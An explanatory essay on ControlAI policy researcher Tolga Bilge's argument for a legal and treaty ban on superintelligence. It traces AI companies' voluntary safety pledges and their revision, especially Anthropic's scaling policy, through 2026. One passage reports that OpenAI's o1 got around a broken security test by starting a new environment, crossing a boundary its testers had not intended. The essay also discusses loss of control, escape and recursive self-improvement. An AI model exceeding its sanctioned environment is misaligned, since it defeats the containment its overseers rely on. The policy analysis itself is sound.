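# Tolga Bilge's case for banning superintelligence instead of relying on AI companies' voluntary safety commitments

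## Company pledges and Bilge's treaty proposals, 2023–2024

Tolga Bilge is a policy researcher at ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. He argues that AI companies' voluntary safety commitments cannot prevent the worst risks of superintelligence, because the companies can rewrite their promises and competition gives them reason to. He concludes that governments must ban its development by law and international treaty.

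On his Bluesky profile, Bilge calls himself a superforecaster, a term for someone with an unusually accurate record of predicting events. The RAND Forecasting Initiative counts 529 forecasts by him on 100 questions. His profile also lists two treaty projects from 2023, an open letter urging an international AI treaty and a draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. In 2024 he wrote the plan *A Narrow Path* with Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and director, Dave Kasten and James Newport. Miotti has explained the plan in his own words, and ControlAI has issued briefs without a named author. These sources are better evidence of ControlAI's position than of Bilge's.

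### Why ControlAI expects extinction

*A Narrow Path* states, "We do not know how to control AI vastly more powerful than us," and concludes from this that an attempt to build superintelligence would put the human species at risk.

Miotti explained the steps in October 2024, in the Future of Life Institute Podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Developers produce a modern language model through mathematical optimisation rather than by writing it line by line, and they learn what it can do only after training, sometimes long after release. Scaling laws, which relate computing power to performance, let them predict that a larger model will be stronger, but not which abilities will appear. The usual method of making a model behave, which rewards answers that people like, gives little information about how it will act in an unfamiliar setting. Companies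 also want agents that act on their own, and they already use AI to speed up AI development. Miotti's worst case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human involvement, too fast for people to follow.

Miotti then concluded that, without safeguards, extinction is the default outcome. His earlier points give good reason to fear losing control of a system that developers cannot predict or correct, but they do not show that everyone would die. That would also require an account of what the system would pursue and why human survival would be in its way, and Miotti offered little more than a comparison with a powerful adversary. He acknowledged that some people are sceptical.

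Timing is uncertain too. *A Narrow Path* puts superintelligence three to fifteen years away, and Miotti said the exact figure mattered less than the unsolved problem of control. In a discussion of the plan on the forum LessWrong, one reader checked the sources in its introduction and found some of them weak. Another objected that the plan presented superintelligence as a matter of "when" for the companies, while its sources used the less certain phrases "I expect" and "could arrive".

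A weaker premise than Miotti's has much wider support. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It gives no probability and does not propose a ban, so it cannot settle whether superintelligence should be banned. But a ban does not strictly need Miotti's stronger claim, because even a modest chance of extinction could justify a ban if it would work and its drawbacks were acceptable.

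The premise also narrows what should be banned. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation*, Bilge's colleagues Leahy and Alfour locate the extinction risk in superintelligent systems and oppose a ban on new American data centres because they think it would miss the danger. Miotti likewise expected most labour to be automated even without superintelligence.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 President Biden hosted seven companies at the White House, namely Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model),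 invite outsiders to report flaws, label AI-generated content and publish their systems' limitations. Finally, they agreed to research AI's social harms and use advanced AI to help address problems such as cancer and climate change.

The White House published a fuller text, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, that September, when eight more companies joined. It includes a promise to test models for biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattack risks, and the ability to copy themselves. Self-copying is the closest the document comes to covering loss of control. The commitments do not require a company to stop training or withhold a model, whatever the test results.

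The pledges were also narrow in scope. The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that where the July pledges mentioned particular systems, they meant models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time. This excluded every system already on sale. The September text used each company's own most advanced model as the threshold.

The White House's companion paper, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), called the promises a first step. The September text says that the companies intended to keep them until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Until then, a company could decide on its own to drop a promise. A company that made a flagrantly false promise faced some legal risk because American consumer law forbids deceptive claims, but the commitments themselves contain no penalty and appoint nobody to judge a breach. Biden signed an executive order on AI in October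 2023, and his successor revoked it in January 2025.

Anthropic went further on 19 September 2023, when it published its responsible scaling policy (RSP), a name soon used for similar policies elsewhere. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and placed Anthropic's models of the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or textbook, or if it showed early signs of acting autonomously.

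If tests found level 3 abilities, Anthropic had to have level 3 security and safeguards in place. If it did not, it would pause training or hold back the model until it did. The company was to repeat the tests each time it increased effective computing power fourfold. It had not yet defined level 4, but promised to do so before it trained a level 3 model. The policy addressed the main weakness of the White House list by attaching a consequence to a bad test result.

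Anthropic still wrote the policy, ran the tests and judged the results. Its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a say in choosing directors, and the company did change its terms in 2026. The first version included an exception under which Anthropic might substantially loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly towards catastrophe. A breach would have brought embarrassment and perhaps internal consequences, but no regulator could have ordered the pause.

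Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, made the third set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at an international summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to name the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

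The commitments were nominally a promise by companies on three continents to stop, but each company set its own thresholds and decided for itself whether it had reached them. Each could also revise its framework later, and the governments that welcomed the commitments set no penalty for breaking them.

### Who else thought promises were too little

Within weeks of Anthropic's policy, Miotti and Wasil (2023) called voluntary commitments "an inappropriate and insufficient response" to extinction risk in *Taking control*. They wanted a multinational consortium to put advanced AI under democratic oversight and a global cap on the computing power used to train any AI system. Akash Wasil listed ControlAI as his affiliation on the paper, so it does not count as outside support.

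Paul Christiano's view counts for more because he had helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies and was recommending them to companies. In October 2023 he wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, because not every developer would adopt them, oversight would be inadequate, and the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. He still thought the policies were worth having, partly because they could help prepare for regulation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that many researchers consider existing efforts insufficient and that many of these efforts rely on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles.

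By the end of 2023, Bilge's view that voluntary commitments were too weak was common ground, even among people who liked the company policies. Most critics did not go as far as his call to ban superintelligence, and asked only for measures such as mandatory testing, licences or legal liability.

### From a cap on computing power to a prohibition

Bilge's first treaty proposal was the open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty*. Its central aim is to prevent "the unchecked escalation" of AI capabilities while preserving the benefits, but it does not call for a ban on superintelligence. Its main proposal is an international limit on the computing power used to train any one model. The limit would fall over time, because better algorithms produce more capable models from the same computing power. The letter also proposes a joint safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre,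 and shared access to models of known, limited capability, so that countries would have less reason to race. A commission would monitor compliance.

The organisers wanted a working group on the treaty at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Their announcement, in Content Engine's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty*, listed Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Luke Muehlhauser, then on Anthropic's board, among the signatories. In an accompanying comment, Bengio said that companies building systems above some level of capability should be "demonstrably safe". That is a condition on development, so signing the letter is poor evidence of support for an outright ban.

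Others were drafting similar proposals. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, from November 2023, proposes a moratorium on training above a set amount of compute. It takes principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties, and from the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, which Bilge lists on his profile.

By October 2024 the aim had become stricter, and *A Narrow Path* set out a plan in three phases. In Phase 0, countries pass laws and create institutions that should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years. Phase 1 adds international bodies so that rivalry between states or a rogue developer does not undo the national rules. Phase 2 is for developing a science of intelligence and using it to build "transformative AI under human control".

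Miotti called the 20 years a forcing function, because a fixed period makes planners check, for each measure, whether the whole set would hold for that long. He thought governments would need most of that period to build institutions and agree on terms. He did not describe its end as a date on which superintelligence becomes lawful, and he said Phase 2 is about transformative AI, not superintelligence.

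Four prohibitions carry Phase 0. The undated brief ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* states them for a national regulator:

- AI systems must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks.
- AI systems must not improve or develop other AI systems.
- AI systems must not be able to escape their designated environments.
- Nobody may develop or deploy an "unbounded" AI, meaning one without a sound argument that it will not use the capabilities of concern.

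The first of these is the actual goal, but it is the hardest to apply because, according to Miotti, no measure of general intelligence exists. The other three work around that difficulty by blocking routes to superintelligence or ways a dangerous system could defeat its safeguards. On the risk of escape, Miotti pointed to a September 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1. The exercise was broken, and the model got around the fault by starting a new environment and solving the task there. It never left the server, but it crossed a boundary its testers had not meant it to cross.

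For day-to-day regulation, the brief proposes licences. A developer would need one to train a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of arithmetic), and a data centre would need one if it can perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second. Applications built on a licensed model would need a third type of licence, with automatic approval if capabilities do not rise significantly. A data centre just under the limit would have to run at full capacity for 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach the training threshold. But ten such centres working together would need less than four months, and the brief requires hardware tracking and customer checks only from licence holders.

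Applicants for a training licence would have to submit plans that match the Seoul commitments, including procedures for shutting down a system that poses unacceptable risk. The brief keeps much of what the companies had promised but gives the decision to a regulator, which could revoke a licence, delete a system or seek criminal charges.

Miotti argued for compulsion because of race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to keep going because it expects its rivals to do so. Even if every company meant well, he said, competition and accidents would defeat a system that relied on goodwill. A company that found a way to control its models could not make the others use it, and neither could a single country. The plan therefore proposes an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency to verify that states are keeping the agreement. Advanced chips would play the role that uranium plays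 in nuclear verification, since they are physical, expensive and come from few suppliers.

The interviewer worried that such a body would hold authoritarian power over technology. Miotti replied that nobody may build a nuclear weapon at home either, and that controlling a few large facilities now would avoid the need for much more intrusive surveillance after dangerous systems had spread. This answer holds only if dangerous AI continues to need large facilities. Miotti conceded in the same interview that compute is an imperfect proxy, because better algorithms and longer computation when a model is used both make it more capable without a bigger training run. A reader of *A Narrow Path* thought the plan's main weakness was that monitoring large data centres does not easily block progress in algorithms.

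Those readers disagreed most sharply over the rule against AIs improving AIs. One argued that it would add little protection and would be either too unpopular to enact or too weak to matter. The plan's defenders answered that it applied only to "found systems", those that mathematical optimisation produces, and not to ordinary software. Another reader pointed out that ChatGPT is a found system, as is nearly every useful AI product. Miotti's examples leave the boundary unclear. He would forbid GPT-4 from contributing considerably to GPT-5 but would allow AI to transcribe a developers' meeting or help design chips. He said engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI were already writing code with a model's help, and he expected the courts to decide when this broke the rule.

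## The record of company promises, 2025 to mid-2026

If Bilge is right about voluntary commitments, companies will drop or rewrite them when they become burdensome. ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* collects examples from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each entry pairs a statement by the company or its chief executive ("What They Say") with an act or later statement that ControlAI considers inconsistent with it ("What They Do"). The collection has no named author, and ControlAI's *Projects* page dates it to January 2025.

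### Broken promises and other inconsistencies

Several entries concern lobbying. Anthropic had called on governments to create testing and auditing regimes, and ControlAI objects that it then lobbied against the testing and auditing proposed in a California bill, SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes to the bill in July 2024. In August, after legislators had amended it, the company told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it. A company can want regulation and still dislike a particular bill, so this is not a broken promise. ControlAI also complains that Anthropic wanted fines only after a catastrophe. This matters more to Bilge's argument, because a fine after the event can't protect against extinction.

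Other entries record a change of tone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once said that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us", and later said that artificial general intelligence would change the world much less than people think. Neither statement was a promise. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been describing the worst case at first and the likely case later.

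One entry does allege a broken promise. ControlAI says that Anthropic promised not to advance the state of the art, then released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and boasted that it "raises the industry bar for intelligence". ControlAI quotes the boast but only paraphrases the promise, and the exact wording matters. In 2023 Anthropic said publicly that one reason it withheld some research was that it did not want to speed up AI progress, which is weaker than a promise never to take the lead.

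OpenAI's pledge to its Superalignment team is a better example. The company set up the team in July 2023 to work out how to control superintelligence, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". About six anonymous sources familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never received anything close to that share. They said its computing power came from the ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely turned down its requests for more. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its two leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". In *OpenAI policy plan*, jeanne-s cites a New Yorker report that put the team's share at between 1 and 2%.

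OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but it could have defended itself by pointing to the pledge's wording. One of his sources said that nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. Under the last reading, OpenAI could not have broken the pledge before 2027, although that reading is hard to maintain once the company has dissolved the team. The pledge also covered only computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would have shrunk as a share of the company's total as OpenAI bought more chips. Nobody outside the company had the right to check any of this.

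More often, companies have withdrawn a promise openly. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, then removed that commitment in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. On 31 March 2025 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to define each safety level before it trained models at the level below, and in May it activated its level 3 safeguards for the first time. That month it also revised its rules so that level 3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic published its reasons, saying that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels and that theft by insiders added little to the risks in question. Neither change was a breach, because Anthropic's rules allowed both.

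### How Anthropic replaced its duty to pause

The largest revision, in 2026, was to the RSP's duty to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

The duty had an exception for extreme emergencies from the start, in the 2023 version. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point out that the second version, from October 2024, widened it. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI but in their own names, think Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was.

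Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the general duty to pause. It divides the old requirements into measures that Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do and recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic put its level 3 protections in the first group and security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model in the second.

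Anthropic has since revised the policy four times, and the latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It still requires a delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has dramatically sped up AI progress, which means roughly doubling its rate. In Anthropic's example, a field that normally advances ninefold in a year would have to advance 81-fold, which is two years' progress in one.

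In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The obligation ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor at that level has strong safety measures. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it does.

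Neither condition applies if a close competitor has weak safeguards, which race dynamics make the most likely case. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" even where the policy does not require it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports such a delay in November, which was voluntary. Another clause commits Anthropic to a significant effort to adopt a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar, but does not necessarily require a delay.

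The policy now relies mainly on disclosure in place of the old duty. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall risk from its models and explaining why the benefits justify it. The reports cover all its public models, and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier reports covered. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, decide.

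Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that outsiders cannot judge it. Since April, the Trust has also been able to demand a review. Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, but the roadmap's goals are "not hard commitments". The company has met at least one of them early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, ahead of a January 2027 target.

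Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change to TIME by saying that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

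Anthropic (2026) also gave technical reasons when it announced the policy. It had expected its tests to show when a model became dangerous, and hoped this would persuade governments and other companies to act. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies did not show that it was high. No single company could provide some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need later. RAND had reported that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

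Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also worried that the old policy discouraged honesty. He thought staff had a strong reason not to find that a model had crossed a threshold if that finding would force the company to stop. He preferred a system in which Anthropic could admit to a high risk without penalising itself. He did not think either version could keep the risk low as a voluntary policy.

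Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but came to support it on balance. They thought Anthropic probably wouldn't have paused anyway, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also valued the reports on internal models, which no other leading company published in a structured way. But they expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have alarmed the public in a way a report would not. They noted that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself and that, by its own reasoning, it should be pushing harder for regulation.

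Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was harsher, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

This record supports Bilge's account of why voluntary promises fail, since Anthropic cites the pressure he describes. It does not show a company breaking a promise to pause after its tests had found danger. Anthropic says that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops while careless ones go on, "has not yet arisen". But it removed the duty to pause before that duty had stopped anything, which is not much better than a breach for someone relying on the promise.

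### An illustration of the race

In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting, although all would be better off if they cooperated. In an illustration with invented numbers, two labs each decide whether to hold back or race, and higher numbers are better for that lab.

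| | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Lab A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A gets 1 more by racing in both cases, and B faces the same choice. So both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

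Now suppose a regulator imposes a fine of 2 on any lab that races. Racing then brings A 2 if B holds back and 0 if B races, compared with 3 and 1 for holding back, so both labs hold back. If the regulator catches a racing lab with probability *p*, the expected fine is 2*p*, which exceeds the gain of 1 from racing only when *p* is above one half. A fine of 10 would work at any probability above one tenth. A regulator that rarely catches racing labs therefore needs heavy penalties, and even these may not deter a lab that expects superintelligence to put it beyond the regulator's reach.

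The labs could also escape the trap without a regulator if A could credibly promise to copy whatever B did. B would then hold back, because each lab would get 3 if B held back and 2 if it didn't. Anthropic's conditions about competitors work a little like this, but the company admits it will often lack the information to know whether they apply.

Karnofsky doubts that the contest between AI companies is really a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies just behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as a chance to overtake it. Such a company might prefer racing to shared restraint, so an agreement among willing companies would not hold it back, though a large enough penalty might.

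The example supports enforceable rules in general but gives no reason to prefer a ban, because a licence or a compulsory safety standard with the same penalty would change the labs' choices in the same way.

### How far companies kept their commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the fullest check on the 2023 White House pledges in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and applied them to the original 15 companies and Apple, which joined in July 2024. A company scored a point on a question if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two of the researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

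The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The 22.9% figure cannot be right, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three requirements, which caps the average at 21%.

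A company could score low without breaking its word, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish what they had done, and there are good reasons to keep security measures private. High scores can also be misleading. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. They could not tell whether the pledges had changed what any company did.

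The study is more useful to Bilge's argument as evidence that outsiders could not verify whether companies kept their promises than as a count of broken ones. A perfect score would not show that a company would stop, since the pledges never required it to.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds. The seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using mostly public material and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and existential safety was the weakest category across the industry.

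The institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which received a failing grade, replied that the index penalises developers who release their models' weights and leave safety controls to customers. These are reasons for caution about the grades, but the finding on pauses is easier to check because it concerns published policies, and Anthropic's policies confirm it. Williams and Freund had warned in the spring that other companies might use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The index shows that three others have also retreated, but not that Anthropic's change was the cause.

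### From company policy to law

The best defence of voluntary policies is that they let companies try out safety measures that governments can later make compulsory. Wildeford compares AI with aviation, where airlines adopted safety standards through their own associations before regulators wrote them into law. He argues that it is hard to write good rules in advance for a technology few people understand, and that a measure already in use gives legislators evidence that it is workable.

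Voluntary standards can also have legal force before any new law passes. In a negligence case, a court may ask whether the company took its industry's usual precautions. The more companies adopt a safety measure, the greater the legal risk for a company that goes without it. But if the leading companies all give up promises to pause, it becomes harder to argue that a careful company would have paused.

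Some evidence supports this defence. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such frameworks. They also say the frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

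But Anthropic credits these laws with requiring developers to create and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is a much weaker requirement than having to stop. Karnofsky has observed that governments find it far easier to require what companies already do than what none of them does. If so, voluntary commitments are a good way to get laws requiring tests and reports, but a poor way to get a compulsory pause, since the companies have been abandoning their own promises to pause.

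Wildeford doubts that the usual path from voluntary commitments to binding rules is fast enough for AI. Aviation had decades to develop its standards, and industries normally learn from their disasters. For example, the collapse of the Austin Dam in 1911 killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. Learning this way would be impossible after an AI disaster that killed everyone. He concludes that voluntary commitments will probably have to become binding rules, and sooner than in other industries. But he also warns against rushing to regulate what legislators do not understand, and he does not call for a ban.

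## Why ControlAI asks for a ban and not a pause, 2025–2026

In January 2025 ControlAI was asking for "binding rules on dangerous AI development". On 12 September it launched a campaign to prohibit the development of superintelligence. *A Narrow Path* had already proposed a prohibition, but the campaign made this ControlAI's main demand to the public and to legislators.

Bilge reposted both announcements on Bluesky, so he evidently supports the campaign, but the reposts do not show why he prefers a ban to a pause. The fullest reasoning comes from his colleagues Miotti, Leahy and Alfour, and from ControlAI's unsigned posts.

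### The Statement on Superintelligence

The idea reached a much larger audience on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence, as reported in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in force until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the first to sign, along with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

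In an American poll that the institute published at the same time, 64% of people said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that figure includes everyone who had no opinion or wanted some other policy. The 64% figure is better evidence, and it shows support for a conditional prohibition, which is weaker than support for a permanent one.

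Signatories disagreed about whether the Statement called for a ban. The AI researcher Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause that many people had requested in a 2023 letter. That letter, as thezvi recalls in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Statement's text fits both readings. Drug companies must show that a new medicine is safe before they sell it, and few people would call that a ban on medicine, but if nobody can meet the Statement's conditions, the effect is the same as a ban.

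ControlAI also took its demand to parliaments. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 British MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister that September in support of a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. The bill would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. In the letter, which ControlAI published, they also asked him to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The government said it did not support the bill.

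### What ControlAI expects from a ban

In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues for a ban because there is no known way to control AI much smarter than people. He cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside a model. Miotti does not compare a ban with a pause, but his premise gives a reason to prefer the ban. A pause with a fixed end date would be safe only if researchers had solved the control problem by then. If nobody can say how long they need, the restriction should stay in force until they succeed. Miotti gives neither an end date nor conditions for lifting the ban.

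ControlAI is more explicit about not banning other AI. It writes in its *Campaign Statement*, "Many AI systems are benign. Superintelligent AI is not". Leahy and Alfour want every country to ban superintelligence, but only to regulate and monitor its "precursors", the chips, techniques and existing models that developers would need to build it. They do not want an outright ban on precursors, because these are useful in war, science and business. A pause on all advanced AI would stop some of that useful work.

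But the enforcement measures Leahy and Alfour suggest would restrict much more than superintelligence. They include export controls on countries that build data centres above a certain level, and sanctions or trade embargoes on countries that "automate too much of their economy". A country could therefore face an embargo for using ordinary AI very widely.

ControlAI's other main argument, which Miotti had already made in 2024, is that a treaty would bind rivals at the same time. Leahy and Alfour propose agreements that take effect only once enough states have joined, so that no country gives up an advantage alone. This is a good answer to race dynamics, but it is an argument for a treaty over national rules, and states could use the same kind of treaty to impose a pause.

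ControlAI wants to stop superintelligence but opposes a moratorium on American data centres because it prefers joint action. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill *S. 4214* (2026) would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. Leahy and Alfour expect that companies would respond by improving their algorithms, running stronger models in existing data centres, or building abroad. They cite an estimate that training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost $43,000, while training an equivalent now costs $73. Some of this nearly 600-fold fall may come from cheaper hardware. They also call the moratorium "unilateral disarmament", because China would have no reason to follow.

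Leahy and Alfour make an exception for superintelligence itself, which they think a country should ban even if others do not. In their view, a country loses nothing by giving up a system it could not control, but a government that disagrees will see the ban as a sacrifice. A national ban would also leave companies free to move their work abroad, an objection Leahy and Alfour themselves raise against the data-centre moratorium.

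### The dispute over an optional pause

In June 2026 Anthropic published a post on recursive self-improvement, and news outlets reported that the company was urging a global pause. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* pointed out that Anthropic had written only that it would be good "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Days later OpenAI published a similar post, in which it favoured an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown "when needed". ControlAI thought both companies were being vague on purpose, to reassure worried people while they kept building, and it called for an international ban.

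ControlAI was right that neither company had called for a pause, but it quoted Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark selectively. It gave only the start of his answer on CNN, where he said that Anthropic would keep building. In the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, one reader supplied the rest, in which Clark said that he had a gas pedal but no brake pedal, and that the world might want a brake pedal. ControlAI also wrote that he had sidestepped the risk of losing control, but he ended that answer by asking how people could keep control of "fleets of scientists". Another reader defended the option to pause as a sensible precaution for anyone who expects AI to go well, even if they don't want to pause yet.

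Unlike a ban already in force, an optional pause lets companies keep building until someone decides the danger is great enough to justify stopping.

Anthropic's position has also changed since June. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up, though progress would "still seem fast". ControlAI could no longer fairly say that Anthropic wanted only an option, but Amodei's proposal would slow the approach to superintelligence without forbidding it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that safety experts made much the same complaint about the slowdown law he later proposed.

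### How a ban differs from a long pause

A ban that ends when certain conditions are met is much like a pause of unknown length. *A Narrow Path* even specifies a length, since its first phase is meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years.

The main remaining difference is that a pause with an end date lapses unless governments renew it, while a ban continues until they lift it. A company that dislikes the restriction can wait for a pause to end, but it has to persuade governments to lift a ban. This is an advantage for a ban when the danger is extinction and legislatures are slow, but it also means that a mistaken ban could last a long time.

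Short halts have had mixed results. Biologists adopted a voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA research in 1974 and soon replaced it with safety rules. The nuclear powers' 1958 moratorium on weapons tests broke down in 1961, but two years later they signed a treaty banning tests above ground.

Plans with different labels can also be similar in length. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. The 20 years in *A Narrow Path*, counted from its publication in October 2024, would end in 2044, only four years later. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence to arrive after the delay, while *A Narrow Path* does not plan for its arrival.

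On 3 September 2026, Sanders called for both "an immediate PAUSE on advanced AI development, and a permanent BAN on superintelligence", according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. He and Representative Greg Casar released their bill on 23 September. The ban would have no end date, while the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval before deploying an advanced system. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill includes penalties of up to 20 years in prison and is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

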